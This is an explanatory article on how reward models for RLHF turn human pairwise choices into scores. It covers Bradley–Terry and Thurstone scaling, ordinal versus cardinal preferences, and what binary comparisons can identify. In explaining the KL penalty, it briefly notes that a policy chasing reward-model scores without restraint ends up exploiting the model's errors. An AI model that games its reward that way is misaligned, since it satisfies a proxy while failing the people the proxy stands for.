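# Preference strength in reward models

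## Reward models, comparisons and four meanings of preference strength

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as the answer's score. Developers of language models fit it to human comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network learns from many thousands of these picks to score answers that nobody has judged. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

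Most training sets record which answer a person preferred but not the preference strength, which is how much better the person thought that answer was. The reward model still produces scores with small or large differences between them, and training a language model on those scores uses the size of the differences. It is far from obvious that the differences have much to do with preference strength. Psychologists and economists were arguing over versions of this problem long before language models existed.

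### From a pick to a policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Last, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model in this last step is the policy. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

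Training recipes have grown more complex since. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, much of it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. AI judges also supply some of the comparisons, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Comparisons matter most where no single answer is correct, such as when choosing the tone of a reply to someone panicking about a presentation.

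To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, written r. They score the two answers separately. What connects the scores to the human pick is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A wins at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each p as e raised to the power r gives the form in use today:

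P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, A wins 50% of the time. A gap of 1 raises this to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. The gap equals the log-odds that A is chosen. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Other curves can replace the sigmoid. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the model with a general link function, the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of choice. Using the cumulative normal curve as the link function gives a version of the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

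Fitting means adjusting the network until the picks in the dataset are as probable as possible. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a gap of 0, the loss is 0.69. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Each comparison pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), so the network changes most where its scores contradict the human choice and hardly at all where they agree with it by a wide margin. The loss doesn't depend on the stakes, so at the same gap it is the same for a choice decided by a misplaced comma as for one decided by a lethal dose.

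The policy then trains against this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable they have become than they were under the starting model. It is zero when nothing has changed. The KL penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. A larger β holds the policy closer to its start. (Halpern and colleagues put 1/β where most of the literature puts β, so in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.)

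An average of scores depends on their sizes. Suppose the policy can improve its score by 4 points on one prompt or by 1 point on each of three others, where the prompts are equally common and both changes incur the same KL penalty. It gains more from the first change. If the 4-point gap were only 2 points, it would gain more from the second, even though the ranking of answers to each prompt would be the same. When the KL penalty is weak, as Halpern and colleagues point out, even a small gap can move a lot of probability from one answer to another.

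The reward model learns from binary choices. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the learned reward as a hidden utility that should be interpreted only through the comparisons and rankings it induces. But policy training also uses the size of reward differences, which affects the trade-offs the policy makes.

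### Ordinal and cardinal

Ordinal information gives only an order, such as A over B and B over C. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the differences, such as that the step from C to B is three times the step from B to A. Temperature in degrees Celsius is cardinal in this sense. Its zero and unit are conventions, but whether one afternoon warmed up twice as much as another doesn't depend on them.

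Economists have disagreed about whether preferences are cardinal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should make do with ordinal comparisons. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived cardinal utility from preferences between gambles, which doesn't require measuring pleasure. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B's utility is nine-tenths of the way up from C's to A's.

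Choices involving risk also show most clearly why preference strength is needed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is reliably mediocre. Suppose the risky action goes well 95% of the time. Then it is worth taking only if the good outcome is better than the mediocre one by more than a nineteenth of the amount by which the catastrophe is worse. The order of the three outcomes is the same either way, so a record of which outcomes people prefer can't determine which action is better.

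A more sceptical position is that preference strength may not exist in any stable form. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, including completeness (any two options can be compared) and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). In *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and run along several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one. These are good reasons to doubt precise measurements of preference strength, but they hardly show that a person cares as much about a comma as about a lethal dose, and a rough cardinal scale would be enough to distinguish the two.

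### Four things that go by the name of strength

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a thought experiment to separate different meanings of preference strength. In one comparison, the two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in each comparison, giving it a win rate close to 100%. The Bradley–Terry model converts win rates into reward gaps, so it would treat the two improvements as equally large.

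Win rates close to 100% can correspond to quite different gaps. A rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a rate of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Thousands of judgements per pair might be enough to tell the two apart, but the difference would reflect how often judges make mistakes. A glaring typo that no one overlooks could produce a larger gap than a dangerous drug combination that some laypeople fail to notice. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate. The reward model has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

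The typo and the medical advice differ in importance, which is how much the difference between the answers matters to one person. Kaufmann and colleagues define strength this way, as a difference in utility. The policy also needs to reflect importance when it makes trade-offs. In an illustration with invented figures, Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. One model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 units, and the other is slightly better on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall. In their account, importance means importance to the developer alone, so they avoid having to add up different people's units.

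Preference strength can also mean consistency, or how reliably the same person would make the same choice again. Few people measure it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". A gap in this direction would be expected if people waver more over small differences, but with so few repeats, chance could easily produce a difference of 15 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counts as a failure to repeat, so 58.6% may not be as close to random choice as it looks.

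The spelling example shows why the consistency of a preference cannot be used to measure its importance. A careful reader will always prefer the corrected text but care very little about it. The same reader might hesitate between two quite different treatments for a serious illness and choose differently on different days, while caring a great deal about getting it right.

A third quantity, basic to much of the theory of RLHF, is the share of people who prefer one answer. Halpern and colleagues define the probability that A beats B as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator from the population prefers A. A 70% win rate could mean that everyone leans towards A but sometimes picks B, or that 70% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled picks gives the same reward gap between A and B in both cases.

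The second situation is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators took opposite sides on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreements involved taste or vague prompts rather than mistakes. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people differ over which they would rather read. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators found one answer significantly better while others found the other significantly better. Such a pair can split evenly and look like indifference in the pooled numbers, even though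 hardly any of its annotators are indifferent. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave divided pairs reward gaps much like those for pairs on which people agreed.

The last meaning is the strength a person reports when asked. Many annotation interfaces offer graded labels. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. Almost everyone reduces these labels to chosen and rejected before fitting the reward model, so training ignores the grades. Grades come closer to importance than the other two measures do, since an annotator can choose "slightly better" in the typo comparison and "much better" in the medical advice comparison even though both choices are easy. But grades are only ordered categories. The scale doesn't define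 whether "much" is twice or fifty times "slightly", and two annotators may use the words differently. Stated confidence is also distinct from preference strength, because a person can be completely sure that one answer is a tiny bit better.

These quantities probably rise and fall together over much of ordinary data, so a reward gap built from choice frequencies often works tolerably well as a stand-in for importance. It is less reliable when the quantities diverge, and those cases may well include the serious errors. A policy that could give the best available answer to every prompt, with no risk or trade-offs, would need only the order of preferences, not their strengths. But actual training involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model on binary preferences, 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, even as the overall loss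 fell.

One question is whether preference strength, meaning how much a difference matters, can be recovered from binary choices alone. A separate question is whether a policy trained on preference strength would behave better.

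## How inconsistent choices yield a scale

If someone picks tea 76 times and coffee 24 times, we learn that they prefer tea and also something about how strongly, because people switch more often between options they value similarly. If they had picked tea all 100 times, we would know only which one they prefer. Louis Thurstone based a method of measurement on this idea in a series of 1927 papers on how people judge weights, shades of grey, handwriting and children's drawings. Reward models still rely on his reasoning, but use a slightly different curve to relate the strength of a preference to the probability of each choice.

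### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, supposes that the same item doesn't strike the same person in the same way every time. A handwriting specimen looks a little finer on some occasions than on others. Call its perceived value on one occasion V₁, and let V₁ vary normally around a mean μ₁ with standard deviation s₁, which Thurstone named the discriminal dispersion. A second specimen has V₂, μ₂ and s₂. The rest takes three steps:

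1. The person picks the first specimen whenever V₁ − V₂ is above zero.
2. The difference between two normal values is itself normal. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₂ and its variance is s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂, where r is the correlation between the two values on the same occasion.
3. A normal quantity is above zero with probability Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

So

P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) )

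Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, as a recipe for measuring. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* it reads, in the same symbols:

μ₁ − μ₂ = x₁₂ · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

Here x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that matches the observed proportion. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. The distance is a multiple of the square root, which is the typical size of the fluctuation in the perceived difference. If perceptions never fluctuated, the better specimen would win every time, however small its advantage. With fluctuation, it loses fairly often when it is slightly better and hardly ever when it is far better.

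The unit of the scale is therefore an amount of noise. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposes using the dispersion of one chosen item. The law requires no physical measurement, so it can be applied to the excellence of handwriting, even though nobody knows what physical quantity that would correspond to. It also needs no answer key, because the proportions measure how often judgements agree with each other.

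The correlation r reflects anything that affects both perceptions at once. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference between the two perceptions. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse.

With a separate r for every pair, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, therefore sets out five cases with different simplifications. Case I assumes the same r for all pairs and by his count needs at least five items. Case II extends the law from one judge to a group. Case III sets r to zero but lets each item keep its own dispersion:

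P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Case IV is a shortcut for hand calculation when the dispersions are nearly equal. Case V makes them exactly equal and takes their common value as the unit, which leaves

μ₁ − μ₂ = √2 · x₁₂

Suppose one answer beats another 76% of the time. The matching point on the normal curve is 0.706, and multiplying by 1.414 puts the two answers 1.00 dispersion apart. Thurstone warned against adopting Case V without an experimental test, because equal distances produce equal win rates only if the dispersions are equal, as he explained in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*.

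Distances on such a scale have to add up, so the data can contradict the model. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits the equal-dispersion model to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities for a semester abroad. London comes out 0.42 above Paris, and Paris 0.56 above Stockholm. (The unit is the standard deviation of the difference, so the Case V figures would be 1.41 times as large.) London is therefore 0.98 above Stockholm, which implies that students should prefer it 84% of the time. They did so 86% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. This is not an independent prediction, because the fit also used that pair, but the model had only five free parameters with which to reproduce fifteen proportions.

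### Normal by definition or by assumption

Thurstone argued that normality is not an assumption for a single observer, because no scale of perceived excellence is available before the measurement. The experimenter constructs the scale and spaces the items so that the fluctuations in perceived excellence follow a normal curve.

Stretching and squeezing the scale can make almost any smooth distribution normal for a single item, so the assumption of normality is testable only because one spacing must work for all the items at once. The distance between two items should be the same whichever third item they are compared with. Thurstone reported that most of his experiments came reasonably close to normal, but that certain stimuli did not. The next section takes up the harder question of how far binary choices alone can test the shape of the curve.

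Thurstone treated normality as a matter of definition for a single observer, but he acknowledged that it is an assumption for a group of judges who each see a pair once. He thought the assumption safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a specimen. Nearly all preference datasets for reward models come from groups of judges, so the definition does not apply to them, and their annotators do split, as the MultiPref judgements showed.

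### Bradley–Terry from a different noise

The Bradley–Terry model can be derived the same way, with a different distribution for the noise. Each item's perceived value is again its score plus independent noise, and the person picks the item with the higher value. The noise follows the Gumbel, or double-exponential, distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer upper tail. The probability that the noise is below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

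Suppose the first item's score is higher by d. If its noise happens to be z, it wins whenever the second item's noise is below z + d. Averaging over z gives

P = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)) · exp(−e^(−z−d)) dz

Substituting u = e^(−z) turns this into

P = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u·(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

which is the sigmoid of the score difference. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, give the variance of this noise, which in the present units is π²/6, a standard deviation of about 1.28. A reward gap of 1 therefore equals 0.78 standard deviations of the noise in one answer's perceived value. On this reading, a reward model's scores are in units of human inconsistency just as Thurstone's are.

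The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise, using axioms about choice which imply that people choose each item with probability proportional to its strength. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that Luce's axiom is equivalent to Case V with Gumbel noise instead of normal noise. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) added that other noise distributions also give the formula for comparisons of two items. So even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit to pairs doesn't establish the distribution of the noise.

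At a win rate of 76%, the Bradley–Terry distance is the log-odds, ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15, while the Case V distance is 1.00. Most of this difference comes from the units. The last column below shows the win rate that a Bradley–Terry curve rescaled to agree with Case V at 76% predicts at each Case V distance.

| Win rate | Case V distance | Bradley–Terry log-odds | Rescaled Bradley–Terry win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
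| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55.1% |
| 76% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 76.0% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 89.0% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 4.37 | 6.91 | 99.4% |

The curves differ by at most one percentage point for probabilities up to 90%. A thousand judgements of the same pair leave a standard error of about one point, so ordinary data can hardly distinguish the curves. Vojnović and Yun call it folklore that the various models predict about equally well, but they find that the choice of model can considerably affect how accurately the scores can be estimated.

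The curves diverge in the tails. The rescaled Bradley–Terry curve predicts about six upsets in a thousand at the distance where Case V predicts one. The curves also imply different relative distances. Going from a 99% win rate to 99.9% covers 1.08 units in Case V, about the same as going from 50% to 76%. In Bradley–Terry it covers 2.31 units, twice the step from 50% to 76%. Cardinal information consists of such ratios, so for lopsided pairs much of it comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

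### Debreu's condition on four options

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in "Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility" (1958) that a scale doesn't require choosing a curve in advance. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out his result alongside their own version. Write P(a,b) for the probability of choosing a over b. The aim is a utility function u for which

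P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

If such a function exists, the inequality on the right can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The probabilities must then obey what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition:

if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d)

For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and C beats D 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D.

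Debreu proved that this condition is also sufficient if the set of options is rich enough. This means that if one option beats option a 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, then for every rate in between, some option must beat a at that rate. P(x,z) must also vary continuously with P(x,y) and P(y,z). The resulting scale is unique apart from its zero and unit, so it is cardinal.

Just ranking probabilities can fix the size of differences, because the ranking identifies midpoints. If P(a,c) = P(c,b), then c lies halfway between a and b. Finding further midpoints on either side of c divides the interval into quarters, then eighths, and produces a scale. With few options, the scale is crude. For example, if A beats B more often than B beats C, and A beats C more often still, the ranking shows only that B lies in the lower half of the interval from C to A. *Time will tell* (2018)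 treats the normal and logistic models as special cases of the family that Debreu described.

Real choices can violate the condition. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount an example that the statistician Leonard Savage sent to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he takes the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation.

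Suppose the two close choices are 55% each and the easy one is 99%. In Case V, each close choice is a step of 0.18, and the two steps add up to 0.36, which predicts that the fancy bicycle beats the ordinary one only 60% of the time. An unusual enough curve could still fit these three percentages, but no curve can fit the boy's choices once a pony with a saddle is added. He nearly always takes the saddled pony over the plain one, yet wavers between it and the ordinary bicycle much as before. Debreu's condition implies that the saddled pony should beat the ordinary bicycle at least as often as it beats the plain pony, but it beats the bicycle far less often.

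The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike. Thurstone's full law can account for this through the correlation r between the boy's valuations of the two bicycles. If his enthusiasm for cycling raises and lowers both valuations together, with r at about 0.99, a distance of 0.36 produces a 99% win rate. Case V and Bradley–Terry with independent noise cannot represent the similarity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) makes the same criticism of the classical results of Debreu and Luce, which leave out how differentiated the options are, and describes the resulting failures as a robust pattern in choice data. Two chatbot answers that differ only by a spelling mistake present the same problem as the two bicycles.

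### Discriminability and importance

Even if the choice probabilities satisfy every condition, the scale may not measure preference strength. The objection is that choice frequencies measure discriminability (how reliably a person can tell which option is better) rather than how much the person cares. For example, everyone chooses six cents over five cents and a large sum of money over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

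They suggested excluding choices that never vary, in line with an old adage of psychophysics that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless they are always or never noticed. They did not work out the mathematics. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) develops a version with two utility functions, one that ranks options when the choice between them is certain and another that depends on choice frequencies and applies only where choices vary. This approach does not measure the sizes of differences that people never get wrong, which include many of the serious ones.

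The gap can also misstate preference strength when the win rate is below 100%. Thurstone expected practice to shrink the dispersions, so a trained observer would, on average, perceive each of two lights to be as bright as a novice does, but would confuse them less often. Suppose training halves the dispersions of an annotator who used to pick the better of two answers 76% of the time. The better answer's win rate rises to 92% and the Bradley–Terry gap rises from 1.15 to 2.46, because the annotator has become more accurate without caring any more than before.

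Baccelli and Mongin object on more philosophical grounds that the axioms behind these scales mention only choice probabilities, and so don't justify reading the resulting utility differences as differences in preference. They make the same criticism of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities derived from gambles, which in their view show attitudes to risk. They find the case for random choice even weaker, because theorists developed these models for people who have no stable ordering or who make mistakes when acting on it. It would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences. Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes had been more hopeful in 1965, treating choice probabilities as another way to obtain utility differences, though they conceded that they couldn't fully accommodate Savage's example.

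A defender can put preference strength into the axioms. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) starts from rankings of options, of pairs by intensity of preference, and of choices by how easy they are. It gives conditions under which one cardinal utility represents all three rankings and choice frequencies can reveal it. This answers the complaint about missing axioms but doesn't show that people satisfy them. The example of the spelling mistake suggests that they often don't, since an easy choice can matter very little.

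A defender of the cardinal reading can answer the practice example more easily. If practice halves every dispersion, all distances double but their ratios stay the same, and cardinal information requires only the ratios. Equal noise across all items is plausible for Thurstone's lifted weights, which experimenters made alike in everything except heaviness, but it is a strong assumption for chatbot answers that range from a line of code to advice about a marriage.

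Thurstone defended his scale by arguing that distance on a mental scale has no other meaning. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit "frankly subjective" and pointed to its formal checks of internal consistency. His defence is weakened by the fact that choice frequencies are not the only evidence about preference strength. People also pay for things, accept gambles and report how much better one answer is, and a scale can be perfectly consistent while conflicting with all of these. The defence is strongest when the pairs are of a similar kind, people judge them with similar care, and win rates are well below 100%. Under those conditions, a higher win rate is decent evidence of a larger difference in value.

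## What binary comparisons can and cannot identify

Even if choice frequencies reflect differences in value, as Thurstone assumed, unlimited comparisons might not determine the scale. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that rewards are only partly identifiable from comparisons, because several reward functions can fit even an infinite dataset equally well. Some differences between these functions have no effect on a trained policy, while others change which policy is best.

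### Constants, units and perfect consistency

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so these comparisons can't show whether a good sonnet deserves a higher score than a good tax calculation. Policy training doesn't require this information, because the policy can't choose its prompts and the extra 5 points raise its average score by the same amount whatever it writes.

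The constant is harmless only because each prompt ends with one scored answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which an agent takes many steps and is rewarded at each. In one grid world, the reward for every step is −1, so the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. Adding 2 makes the reward for every step +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. People who compared segments of equal length by their total reward would make the same choices in both cases.

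Binary comparisons also don't determine the unit of the scale. Multiplying all the scores and all the noise by 10 would leave every choice the same. Bradley–Terry training sets the unit by convention, by fixing the width of its logistic curve. The arbitrary unit matters little if all prompts share it, because doubling every score has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient β.

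Rewards do need a common unit across prompts, though. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all possible models in the same order exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a single positive number, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. A separate multiplier for each prompt would change the trade-offs between prompts. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the common unit depends on an assumption about the noise in their judgements. Suppose those judgements fluctuate three times as much on medical questions as on recipes. A reward gap of 3 between two medical answers then produces the same win rate as a gap of 1 between two recipes, and a Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap. The problem is worse if the noise also varies by answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise data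 alone can't uniquely determine both the mean and the spread of each answer's reward (see the next section).

Perfectly consistent choices identify only the order of the options, so more reliable annotators supply less information about preference strength. If an annotator always picks C over B and B over A, scores of 0, 1 and 100 for A, B and C fit those choices just as well as scores of 0, 1 and 2.

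### How much depends on the link function

Real annotators are not always consistent, but the analyst needs a link function to convert their win rates into reward gaps. Suppose unlimited data give the following win rates for three answers.

| Comparison | Win rate | Gap under the logistic curve | Gap under a jagged curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| C over B | 88% | 2 | 9 |
| C over A | 95% | 3 | 10 |

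The jagged curve runs in straight lines from 50% at a gap of 0 to 73% at 1, 88% at 9 and 95% at 10, then up to 100%. Below zero it is the mirror image, so it treats both answers symmetrically. It always increases and fits the data perfectly. Every increasing curve makes the step from B to C larger than the step from A to B, because 88% is more than 73%, but the ratio of the larger step to the smaller can be any number above 1.

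The jagged curve is odd because it describes judges whose perceptions usually wobble by less than 1 unit but occasionally by 9 or 10. An analyst might assume that larger wobbles are never more likely than smaller ones, so the curve must flatten steadily as the gap grows. If the first gap is a and the second is b, the slope between them, 0.15/(b − a), must then lie between 0.07/a and 0.23/a, which puts b between about 1.65 and 3.1 times a. This mild assumption rules out a ratio of 9 but doesn't establish that the ratio is 2.

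The normal and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart. A normal curve fitted to the first two rates gives gaps of 0.616 and 1.179, a ratio of 1.91, and predicts a rate of 96.4% for C over A, compared with 95.3% under the logistic curve. If someone knew the first two rates exactly, they would need about 1,500 comparisons of C with A to separate the predictions by two standard errors. In practice they would have to estimate all three rates, which would take more comparisons. Choosing the wrong curve matters little here, since 1.91 is close to the logistic ratio of 2. It matters more for lopsided pairs, where the two curves diverge.

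A fourth answer can reveal the relative size of the steps between answers, which three can't, because it allows Debreu's method of finding midpoints. Suppose D beats B 73% of the time, the same rate at which B beats A, so that B lies halfway between A and D. If D beats A 88% of the time, the step from B to C must be exactly twice the step from A to B. Under the jagged curve, D would beat A only 75% of the time. It would take about 45 comparisons of D with A to separate 75% from 88% by two standard errors.

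Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, makes this idea general. Suppose two sets of scores fit the same choice probabilities, each with its own link function. Some increasing function m must then convert the gaps of one set into the gaps of the other. Among any three answers, the two smaller gaps add up to the largest one, under both sets of scores, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

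This is Cauchy's functional equation, and an increasing function that satisfies it can only multiply its input by a constant. The two sets of scores can therefore differ only in their common unit and in a constant per prompt, neither of which affects the ranking of models. The result requires at least three possible answers to a prompt, comparisons among all of them, and enough variety in the gaps for the equation to hold across the whole range.

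It also requires the same link function for every pair and every prompt. Kallus considers the case where the noise can differ from pair to pair, provided the better answer wins more than half the time. For a flexible reward model, the data then determine only the sign of each gap. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a training method designed for unknown link functions, uses only the sign, on the grounds that recovering the full numerical reward is difficult if not impossible.

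Sports statisticians Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) fix the scale another way in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*. They leave the noise distribution unknown but add a measured advantage, which must vary continuously and be independent of the noise. Differences in merit can then be measured by how much of this advantage a weaker team needs to draw level. The advantage must also cover the right range. In their toy example, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and one side always has an advantage of more than 2. The advantage decides every match, so any difference in merit between 0 and 1 produces the same results. If the advantage instead takes every value between −5 and 5, the difference becomes identifiable. Chat data have no obvious equivalent. Length varies almost continuously, but fifty extra words might improve one answer and spoil another.

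Assuming the wrong link function can also damage the policy. Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons from curves with an increasingly flat stretch around zero and trained policies on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, assumes a logistic curve. Its policies earned less true reward the further the true curve was from logistic, while the reward from methods that estimated the curve during training fell less. A test with a small language model and simulated preferences showed the same pattern, though over only four runs.

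### One comparison per pair

These results assume that the analyst knows the win rate for each pair. Datasets usually record only one choice per pair, so all of a reward model's information about how far apart two responses are comes from how the network generalises across pairs.

Suppose a network represents 1,000 pairs of answers in much the same way because one answer in each is politer, and the politer answer wins 700 times. The loss is lowest when politeness adds 0.85 to the score, which is the log-odds of 70%. The network's internal features determine which pairs it groups together like this. If they group a wrong dose with other factual errors, the score gap for the wrong dose reflects how often people reject factual errors in general.

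The simplest version of such a model assigns a weight to each of k features and sums the weighted features. *Unlimited* data determine the weights if the differences between compared answers vary in all k directions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) attributes this condition to Zhu and colleagues (2023). If the politer answer in every pair were also longer by a proportionate amount, the data would determine only the combined effect of politeness and length. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, where the scores of two answers are meaningfully comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them or their features.

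Real choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model at all, as with Savage's pony and bicycles. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, measured by average KL divergence over the pairs in the dataset. The learned reward gaps therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected as well as on what people prefer. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the learned choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 points when it was false. More data would shrink the error towards zero only if the model were true.

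The way developers construct their pairs matters too. They sometimes have a strong model write the winning answers and a weak model write the losing ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two models write independently of each other, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and an answer's score is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model write the answer y to the prompt x. This score is perfectly identifiable, but it measures how typical an answer is of the strong model. A harmless opening phrase that only the weak model uses would receive a very low score. Pukdee and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when the winner is an edited version of the loser, which is how one would naturally build a pair that differs by a spelling mistake.

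### Separable data and unbounded gaps

A large network can often score every chosen answer in its training set above the rejected one. Statisticians call such data separable. Doubling all the scores then lowers the loss on every comparison, however large the gaps already are. The loss approaches zero but never reaches a minimum, so the gaps keep growing until something other than the comparisons stops them.

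The simplest case is a model in which each pair has a gap g of its own that training can adjust freely. Gradient descent raises g in proportion to 1/(1 + e^g). The growth slows down as g gets larger but never ends, and training ten times as long adds roughly 2.3. If the developers add a penalty of λg²/2 to discourage large gaps, g settles where

1/(1 + e^g) = λg

The gap is 1.6 when λ is 0.1, 3.4 when it is 0.01 and 5.2 when it is 0.001. The same choice therefore implies a win rate of 84%, 97% or 99.5%, depending on a setting unrelated to the annotator. Every pair in this model gets the same gap, whether the rejected answer contains a typo or recommends a lethal dose. Real networks share features across pairs, so their gaps differ, but early stopping and regularisation still strongly affect the overall size of the gaps.

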